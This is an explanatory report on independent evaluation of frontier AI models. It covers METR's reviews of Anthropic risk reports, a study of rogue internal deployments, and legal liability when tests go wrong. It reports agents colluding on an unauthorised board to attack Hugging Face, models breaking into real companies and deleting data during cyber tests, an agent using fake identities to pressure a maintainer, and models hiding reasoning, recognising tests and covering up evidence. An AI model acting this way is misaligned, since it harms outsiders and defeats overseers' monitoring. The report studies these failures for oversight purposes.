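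The time evaluators get varies just as widely. Some see a model only after its release, and others get more than 20 business days beforehand. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with more time can fix a faulty test or design a new one for the model, and is less likely to report a danger that does not exist.

### One claim at each level

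Suppose Orrery, the imaginary developer, claims that its new model cannot write a working attack on a fully updated hospital server, and Calder, its verifier, checks the claim.

With AL1 access, Calder sets the task 100 times and the model fails every time. But a model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row about once in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker may also try more often than Calder did. Even with a success rate of 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Calder also can't be sure whether the model was unable to write the attack or held back.

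With AL2 access, Calder can use the log-probabilities to estimate how close the model came to writing the crucial lines, including in attempts that failed. This lets Calder detect some success rates too low to show up in 100 attempts. Orrery also shares its internal test results, which show that the model does better when it can run its code and correct the errors. Calder repeats the task that way, and the model still fails.

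With AL3 access, Calder trains the model on examples of similar attacks. If the model had been holding back, this would probably bring out the ability. Calder's conclusion grows stronger at each level:

1. **AL1:** The model did not write the attack in 100 attempts.
2. **AL2:** The model is unlikely to write it in 1,000 attempts, even with the best tools Calder knows.
3. **AL3:** The model probably can't write it, even if someone trains it to.

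ARC Evals could not draw the third kind of conclusion about GPT-4 in 2023 because it could not train the model. Even with full access, Calder would learn nothing about Orrery's other models or about tools that attackers have yet to invent.

Deeper access also creates risks and extra work for the developer. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model that never refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators work through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. They note that the interface and other safeguards would take staff time.

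### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks, with varying access. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models.

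For its October 2025 review, METR read unredacted drafts and gathered further evidence through written exchanges and conversations. It agreed that the risk was low and considered the redactions justified on balance. Its main disagreement was about what the model could conceal. Anthropic's case relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, which would make it easier for monitors to notice a plot. METR objected that simpler thoughts, such as noticing a test, might not appear in the written reasoning. It thought Opus 4 was unlikely to be doing much "instinctual" reasoning of this kind, but the tests in the report could not rule it out.

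Anthropic gave METR similar material for a March 2026 review of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

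### The report that did not support its conclusion

The next review, in May 2026, was more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined an argument with three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
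2. AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

The evidence for the first step was thin. Opus 4.6 had mastered most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

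Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or changed their minds. METR warned that following up only on answers that implied more risk could bias the result, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. The survey's wording may also have biased the result. Its title gave the subject as a higher danger level in Anthropic's policy, and a label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

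METR also found gaps in the rest of the argument. It thought the second step was probably right, but Anthropic had offered no explicit argument for it, and METR lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to check it. The gap in the third step was that AI systems could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it. If they did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become dangerously fast even if people still chose the direction.

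METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied mostly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but evidence from public use comes too late to inform the decision whether to release a model.

METR (2026) published two versions of the review. In the original, METR assessed the report as Anthropic had written it. The updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five it contacted had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to disclose this and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey. METR therefore dropped one significant criticism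 and one minor one from the updated version.

Both versions keep the central finding that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. The corrections would make Anthropic's account of the survey accurate without strengthening the survey itself. METR recommends that readers use the original. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it let METR publish it and made no redactions.

### What eleven weeks of access added

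By November METR had seen far more evidence on the same subject. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation that used internal benchmark scores, staff polls and interviews. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still controlled the research.

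The estimate depended on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Including the newest internal models made that reading implausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with access only to public models could reasonably have concluded that the underlying pace had not changed.

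The interviews and polls are weaker evidence. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had warned in May, based on its own controlled trials, that people judge poorly how much AI helps them. Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so something other than individual output must also limit how fast the models improve.

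METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, drew on this evidence to assess the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

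Anthropic disputed little of this. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the heavy redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its own policy.

In May, METR could say that Anthropic's case was weak, and six months later it could quantify what was happening. But access still left some questions open. According to METR, much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

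Other reviews that autumn drew on much less evidence. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Readers who know only that METR reviewed both sections of the August report could easily give the two reviews the same weight.

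### A trial with four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

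METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

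The method has a clear advantage over a test before release, because a developer may use a model internally for months before the public sees it. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR wrote the public report itself, and no company could veto it. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

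The companies still had a lot of influence. Any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out, if it left before approving its information. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions. The report is good evidence that the danger existed across the industry, but it is much less useful to a regulator or customer who wants to know which company manages the danger worst.

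### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, agents at OpenAI did work together without permission. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

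The report by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, published on 26 August, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, rather than to get the answers.

The three investigators had six days on site. If they had divided the 70,000 items equally and worked eight hours a day, each would have had about seven seconds per item. Unless they did most of the reading elsewhere, they must have relied on searches, samples or software for much of the material. These methods are enough to establish that the agents cooperated on a large scale, but they are less reliable for ruling something out, since a plan discussed in a handful of messages would be easy to miss.

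The investigators' conclusion about motive is also less certain than their account of events. A message on the board is direct evidence that one agent contacted another, but to find out why the agents attacked, the investigators had to interpret what the agents wrote. METR had already argued in its review of Opus 4 that some of a model's reasoning may never appear in writing.

A study of one incident also can't show how often agents do something similar unnoticed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR later asked to analyse more of OpenAI's internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as an example. The agreement OpenAI signed in November instead covers misbehaviour in a single training run.

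### Testing the monitors

Developers use monitoring systems to catch misbehaviour by the agents they run internally. METR has tested these systems at two companies. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood employee also found new vulnerabilities.

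In a few weeks, one or two outsiders found weaknesses that the companies apparently did not know about. One successful attack proves that a monitor has a weakness, but the exercises can't show how many are left, because a failed attack may mean only that the attacker ran out of ideas or time.

Weak monitors also make other evidence less reliable. If a company reports that its models have never attempted sabotage, an evaluator has to ask whether the monitors would have caught an attempt. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect the tools that record the systems' activity as carefully as other critical security systems. Without that protection, a model could mislead an investigator even if the company was honest and handed over every log.

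### Good faith and small teams

Most evaluators rely on the developer to give them the right model and complete records. In the May review, for example, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees who had changed or clarified their answers. METR had no particular reason to distrust the summaries, but it could not check them against the conversations. Access to the company's internal messages would solve this problem but would not rule out deliberate deception, since a company could keep what it wanted to hide out of those messages. For this reason, only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception.

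Access is also of limited use if evaluators have little time. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people, in a company of thousands. Suppose the company's records contain 20 serious problems, scattered at random, and the team can read a tenth of the records. It has an 88% chance of finding at least one problem (1 − 0.9²⁰), but on average it will find two and miss 18. If there is only one serious problem, the team has a 90% chance of missing it.

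Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag, has seen this happen in audits of large organisations. Two auditors make real discoveries in the areas they reach, and he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He recommends adding evaluators as models become more capable. However, good evaluators don't read at random. A team that knows where problems usually occur will do better than these figures suggest, though it will still be much better at finding faults than at certifying that there are none.

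### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. This was METR's main concern about Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6. More attempts would have made Calder's estimate for Orrery's model more precise, but more tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. If a model recognises every test, 10,000 well-behaved runs provide no more evidence about its conduct in real use than 100 do.

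More access would help somewhat, because an evaluator could compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. But nobody yet has a method that reliably distinguishes a model that behaves well from one that is only pretending to. METR's recommendations to Anthropic included deeper research into this problem and into misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

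### Results that don't carry over

Even an accurate result may not apply to a different task. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR measures it mainly on software tasks, and a model's score on those is weak evidence of its skill in a biology laboratory.

The tests are also becoming too easy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that METR put an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, with a wide confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had access to the model but did not have enough long, hard tasks to find its limits. Anthropic had the same trouble and fell back on a survey of 16 people.

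Results can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had finished training at least two more.

### Problems that access alone won't solve

Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That would be a large improvement for the public. But several of the problems above affect the company's own researchers as much as METR's, so sharing everything the company knows would not solve them.

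| Limit | What more access or staff would do | What needs better science |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses or summarises the evidence | Let evaluators search the original records | Ways to detect false or missing records |
| Small teams read only part of the material | More people and time would cover more of it | Reliable software to check the rest |
| Monitors miss misbehaviour | Let outsiders attack the monitors and find holes | A way to estimate how many holes are left |
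| Models recognise tests | Allow comparison with real use and a look inside the model | A way to tell whether good behaviour is genuine |
| Models outgrow the tests | Very little | Longer and harder tasks |
| Results may not apply elsewhere | Show how people really use the model | Evidence about which tests predict which dangers |
| The evidence has several interpretations | Little, if the developer is unsure too | Better measures of what causes progress |

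The distinction matters when an evaluator reports no sign of danger. If the developer withheld evidence, a regulator can order it to open its files and have the evaluator try again. If the tests are inadequate, that order won't help, and the regulator has to decide how much risk to accept while researchers look for better tests. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for that research, and the leading companies to try out AAL-3 audits before anyone needs to rely on them.

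## Who answers when an outside provider fails

Testing a dangerous model can harm people who have nothing to do with AI. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests built by the contractor Irregular. The developers and Irregular have given different explanations of what went wrong, and it is not clear who would have to pay for the damage.

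### The break-ins

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off their usual safeguards for these exercises, which is safe only if the model can't reach a real network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

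The incidents came to light only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident, and it says it had told all the developers concerned by the end of the month.

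| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Its own search, 24 July | 30 July | Three, plus the owners of other systems that ran a malicious program |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | A further search in August | September | Unnamed third parties |
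| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | No date given | Irregular, late July | 5 August | One outside service |
| Google | May | Irregular, late July | 18 September | Three companies |

Anthropic has reported more damage by its models than any of the other companies. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

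OpenAI (2026) reported one affected website and said Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data. According to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Meta acknowledged that its model had hacked an outside service but did not name the service.

Google took the longest to tell the public. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google notified authorities and made sure the three companies knew. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not think the break-ins warranted public disclosure, because they had not harmed the companies. Google confirmed the break-ins about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

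### Conflicting explanations

Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and accepted that precautions on either side could have prevented the incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional, but defends controlled access as sometimes necessary because real attackers use the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a source told the news site Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically used the internet. If so, the failure began before anyone configured a machine, when the companies left those procedures partly unsettled.

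The accounts also differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traced the problem to one, whereas Anthropic counted a different scenario in each of its first three incidents.

Another disagreement is about how much to blame the models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the disclosures describe one supplier's faulty test environment rather than four developers losing control of their models. Anthropic's July statement took a similar view, because Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise in its written reasoning.

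In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

A contractor can reasonably be blamed for an open internet connection, but not for a reckless model. How much Irregular is to blame therefore depends partly on research that outsiders can do only with the developer's help. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate and access to transcripts, and has permitted employees to share confidential information with it. Collecting transcripts for METR has already led Anthropic to find the January incident, which its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched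 about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But the access Anthropic describes covers its own records and staff, so METR would need Irregular's cooperation to establish what the contractor knew.

### Who could demand an explanation

Irregular owed its customers an explanation, and they could demand one because they could take their business elsewhere. This accountability to customers worked fairly well. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models until it had new rules. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would keep working with the company.

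The developers and Irregular also owed an explanation to the affected organisations, which could not demand one until someone told them about the break-in. Anthropic offered to help its victims repair the damage, but neither its July statement nor those of OpenAI and Irregular mentioned compensation. American states require organisations to notify people when a breach exposes their personal data, and the duty usually falls on whoever holds the data. The victims may therefore have had to answer to their own customers for a break-in that an AI developer and its contractor had caused.

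The public had no comparable right to an explanation. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required their disclosure. Irregular knew about all four developers in July but let its customers speak first. Its own account, which CyberScoop covered in mid-August, referred to "a few" customers without naming them. Irregular wrote in the post that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, yet Google did not comment for another month. Irregular may have revised the post later, or not counted Google as a relevant customer.

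Public authorities could demand more information, but they too relied largely on what companies chose to tell them. Google notified authorities, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry. Senators can demand documents and change the law, but they can't award damages to an injured company.

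### What contract and negligence law can offer

When several organisations each do part of a job, an injured person may be unable to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Suppose a hacked company sues a developer and its contractor. The evidence suggests a 45% chance that only the developer was careless, 45% that only the contractor was, and 10% that neither was. A civil court normally requires the company to show that its case against each defendant is more likely true than not, so the company loses both cases, even though there is a 90% chance that one of them was careless.

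The contract between the developer and the contractor may say which of them bears the loss, but the injured company usually can't enforce it because it isn't a party to it. English law makes an exception if the contract gives outsiders that right or includes a promise for their benefit. A developer and a contractor could therefore promise to compensate anyone their tests injure, but they have little reason to do so unless an insurer or the law requires it.

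Negligence law is more promising because it doesn't require a contract. In countries such as England and the United States, the company would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Anthropic's statement would help show a lack of reasonable care, because it lists precautions that Anthropic or Irregular could have taken, such as checking the internet connection before the tests and watching the logs live. If a court finds both careless and can't divide the damage between them, English law lets the company recover the full amount from either, while the rules in American states vary.

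A claim could still fail or recover very little. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The defendants could also argue that the victim was partly at fault, which might lead a court to reduce the damages. Irregular wrote that the site in its main incident lacked several common security practices.

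A business is also not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so the injured company would need to show that the developer itself was careless. Otherwise it could recover only from Irregular, a start-up that raised $80 million last year and has reported annual revenue in the millions. That money might cover the damage from a hacked website, but probably not from a serious attack on a bank.

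### The UK institute's test

Government testers can make similar mistakes. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. Within about an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

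AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran, but its general security monitoring detected the activity after three days. Anthropic's incidents with Irregular went unnoticed for months.

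AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and the public the next day. It also worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to notify the users the agent had contacted. If the agent had caused damage, the victim would have had a clearer route to an explanation than Irregular's victims had, because people can sue the British government for its employees' negligence, and members of Parliament can question the responsible minister. Dividing the blame would still have been difficult, because AISI designed the test, while Anthropic supplied the model and allowed AISI to switch off its safeguards.

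### More places for thieves to look

AISI, like Anthropic, has asked METR for an independent review. METR also runs similar tests, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence that its agents had hacked outsiders. But METR has had trouble keeping attackers away from its systems.

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents on 31 August. In March, attackers stole an access key for public AI models from a researcher's personal cloud server and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily. The developer had also supplied the credits free, so METR had no bill to check and no spending limit.

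In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently seeking money and possibly access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished test results, including some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR believes the attackers never discovered the flaw and obtained no sensitive information from either incident.

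This is METR's own account, although Calif, a security firm it hired, checked METR's findings about the stolen key. Several AI companies saw the text before publication, and their feedback led to minor changes in wording. The account is still fairly candid. For example, METR admits that it put the faulty service back online after a few days without noticing the bug.

METR had taken security seriously before the thefts. In a post on 17 February, METR (2026) described codenames for unreleased models, six levels of confidentiality, and rules that let only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs. It also held a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time but not whether staff follow them afterwards. The key theft came the following month.

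Other contractors can leak access too. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays an April report that a few people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to The Next Web, a contractor's employee seems to have been involved. Fortune (2026) adds that the group used information hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up, so weaknesses at two suppliers may have contributed to the leak.

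Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the report fairly credible. The claim that its members did not use the model for cyberattacks is much harder to check.

Suppose each organisation with access has an independent 2% chance of a serious theft each year. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Embedding several evaluators, as the open letter proposed, would therefore increase the developer's risk. METR's team at Anthropic reduces the risk by using the company's own hardware, though that gives Anthropic more control over the team's work. Secrecy can also make evaluators less informative. METR's policy, for instance, is that staff should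 avoid sweeping comparisons between developers except in official communications.

### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy would prevent these failures, bring them to light and pay for the damage.

| Remedy | Prevents harm? | Brings it to light? | Pays for damage? | Cost to independence or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter rules for tests | Often | Yes, if someone monitors the test | No | Developers gain influence over how evaluators test |
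| Security standards for evaluators | Often, against theft | Sometimes | No | Small evaluators may lose access |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | No | Yes, by making it safer to report problems | No, and broad protection could block claims | Little for evaluators, but injured outsiders may lose rights |
| Mandatory incident reports | Indirectly | Yes | No, but they give claimants evidence | Developers may permit fewer risky tests |
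| A duty the developer can't contract away | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Developers may demand control or test in-house |

**Rules for tests.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape the test environment first, under close human supervision;
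- check that the task has a solution;
- tell the model which targets and actions are within the rules;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model breaks the rules.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access and reports incidents. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is introducing live monitoring.

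These rules would probably have stopped most of the incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own cases. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

Keeping tests offline also makes them less realistic. An evaluator that wants internet access for an unreleased model must now work out with Anthropic whether the risk is manageable, which gives the developer some influence over the test. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations. Unless developers allow more time, the extra checks will leave less time for testing.

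METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, and added alerts for unusual spending. A common standard could require similar measures of every evaluator, along with tests of whether they work. Large firms could meet it more easily than a university group could. If developers set the standard and judged who met it, they could also use it to exclude a critic, so an independent body should do both.

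**Protection for good-faith testing.** Evaluators may keep quiet about a failure if they fear prosecution or a lawsuit from the developer. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this does not prevent private lawsuits. A statute could stop developers from suing evaluators who test carefully and report what they find. It should still let outsiders sue evaluators who harm them, because otherwise a company whose records were deleted in a test would have even less chance of compensation.

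A legal duty to report incidents would have made the biggest difference to Google's disclosure. If each company had been required to report within 72 hours of learning of its incidents, the deadline would have been 27 July for Anthropic, 1 August for OpenAI, and about 3 August for Google. The law would need a low threshold for harm. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so it probably did not cover these break-ins.

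Freedman and Hadfield want licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act to provide the missing oversight. Adding more outside testers wouldn't be enough, since Irregular was already one. A licence could help if it required verifiers to report their own failures as well as their clients'. A general duty to report would also make it easier for evaluators to speak up, because developers could hardly call them disloyal for obeying the law. But developers might respond by refusing the tests most likely to go wrong, which are often the most informative.

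The law sometimes holds an organisation liable for a contractor's negligence as if the organisation itself had been negligent. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a local authority could be liable in this way to a pupil injured in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The decision relied on the pupil being in the school's care. A company that an AI model hacks by mistake has no such relationship with the developer, so a legislature would probably have to create this kind of liability for developers.

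The injured company could then sue the developer without proving which organisation had left the internet connection open. The developer could recover the money from its contractor, and would have a strong reason to check the contractor's work beforehand. It would also have a reason to control every detail of the test or run it itself. A law could limit this by forbidding developers to influence an evaluator's findings and by requiring insurance that covers both developer and evaluator. Where a public body such as AISI designs and runs the test, the state should bear the liability instead, because developers might otherwise stop lending that body models that have no safeguards.

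## How these arrangements differ from territorial government and military administration

A third party that tests AI systems has functional authority, which is power over one kind of activity wherever it takes place. A government has territorial authority, which is general power over the people and activities within a place. An army that controls foreign land also has general power there, but international law treats that power as temporary. Unlike a government or an army, the tester is an ordinary company under ordinary law, so a company that an AI model hacks during a test can take the tester to court.

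### Six tests

| Test | A third party's function | Territorial government | Military administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does its power come from? | A contract, a licence, or control of something others need | A constitution, or a charter or mandate from a higher authority | Armed control without the consent of the territory's government |
| What matters does it cover? | One task or service | Potentially anything | Potentially anything, but existing law should mostly stay in force |
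| Who is subject to it? | Its clients, and people who depend on them | Everyone in the place | Everyone in the area the army controls |
| Can it use force? | Only as a private person may, unless the state grants more | Yes, through police and prisons | Yes, through soldiers, military courts and internment |
| Can people leave? | Yes, by ending the contract, sometimes at great cost | Only by moving away | Often not safely |
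| What law holds it to account? | Contract, negligence and criminal law, and any licence | Usually its constitution and courts | The Hague Regulations and the Fourth Geneva Convention |

No single test is decisive. A water company is hard to leave and a nightclub doorman uses force, but neither governs anyone.

METR's work at Anthropic is far from government on all six points. It covers one company's risks, and either side could end it. A cloud company comes closer, because a developer it cuts off may not find enough chips elsewhere. But the cloud company has no power over the developer's neighbours, who are not its customers.

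### Companies and the UN as governments

A body can govern without being a state, as the English East India Company did. It began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal charter. In 1765, after its army had defeated the rulers of Bengal and their allies, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The company later ran courts and kept an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian. Farmers who had never traded with the company had to pay it taxes, and it kept collecting them through the famine of 1769–70, when a large part of Bengal's population died. Parliament brought the company under control in stages, ended its trading in 1833, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion.

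After 1765 the company still had shareholders and a head office in London, but it now collected money from people because of where they lived, not because they had bought anything, and it could force them to pay.

The United Nations has governed territory with a much better claim to legitimacy. In June 1999, after a NATO bombing campaign had driven Yugoslav forces out of Kosovo, the Security Council authorised a civilian mission to administer the territory. The mission's first regulation gave it all legislative and executive authority, including control of the courts. In October the Council gave a second mission similar powers in East Timor, which had voted to leave Indonesia. That mission handed power to an independent government in May 2002. Kosovo's own institutions now do most of the governing, although a UN mission remains.

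Both missions had a public mandate and a duty to prepare the inhabitants to govern themselves. But they were hard to hold accountable, because the UN's immunity kept local courts from hearing claims against it. In Kosovo, displaced Roma families lived for years in camps contaminated with lead. A human-rights panel found in 2016 that the mission had violated their rights and recommended compensation. But the panel could only advise, and the UN set up a voluntary fund for community projects instead of paying the families.

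### Próspera

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is a recent attempt by a company to run a territory. Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) explains that Honduras gave 50-year concessions and considerable autonomy to a few zones like it, called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials. The zones had wide powers over their own rules, taxes and institutions, according to la diaria's *Próspera*, which also lists OpenAI's Sam Altman among the project's investors. Próspera says it has 1,700 residents from 40 countries.

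Próspera's supporters can point out that residents sign an "Agreement of Coexistence" with the zone. Few citizens sign anything with their government, so in one sense Próspera rests on firmer consent than Honduras does. But the signatures could not give the zone the power to tax people or keep public order. That power came from Honduran law, which Congress repealed in 2022. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning.

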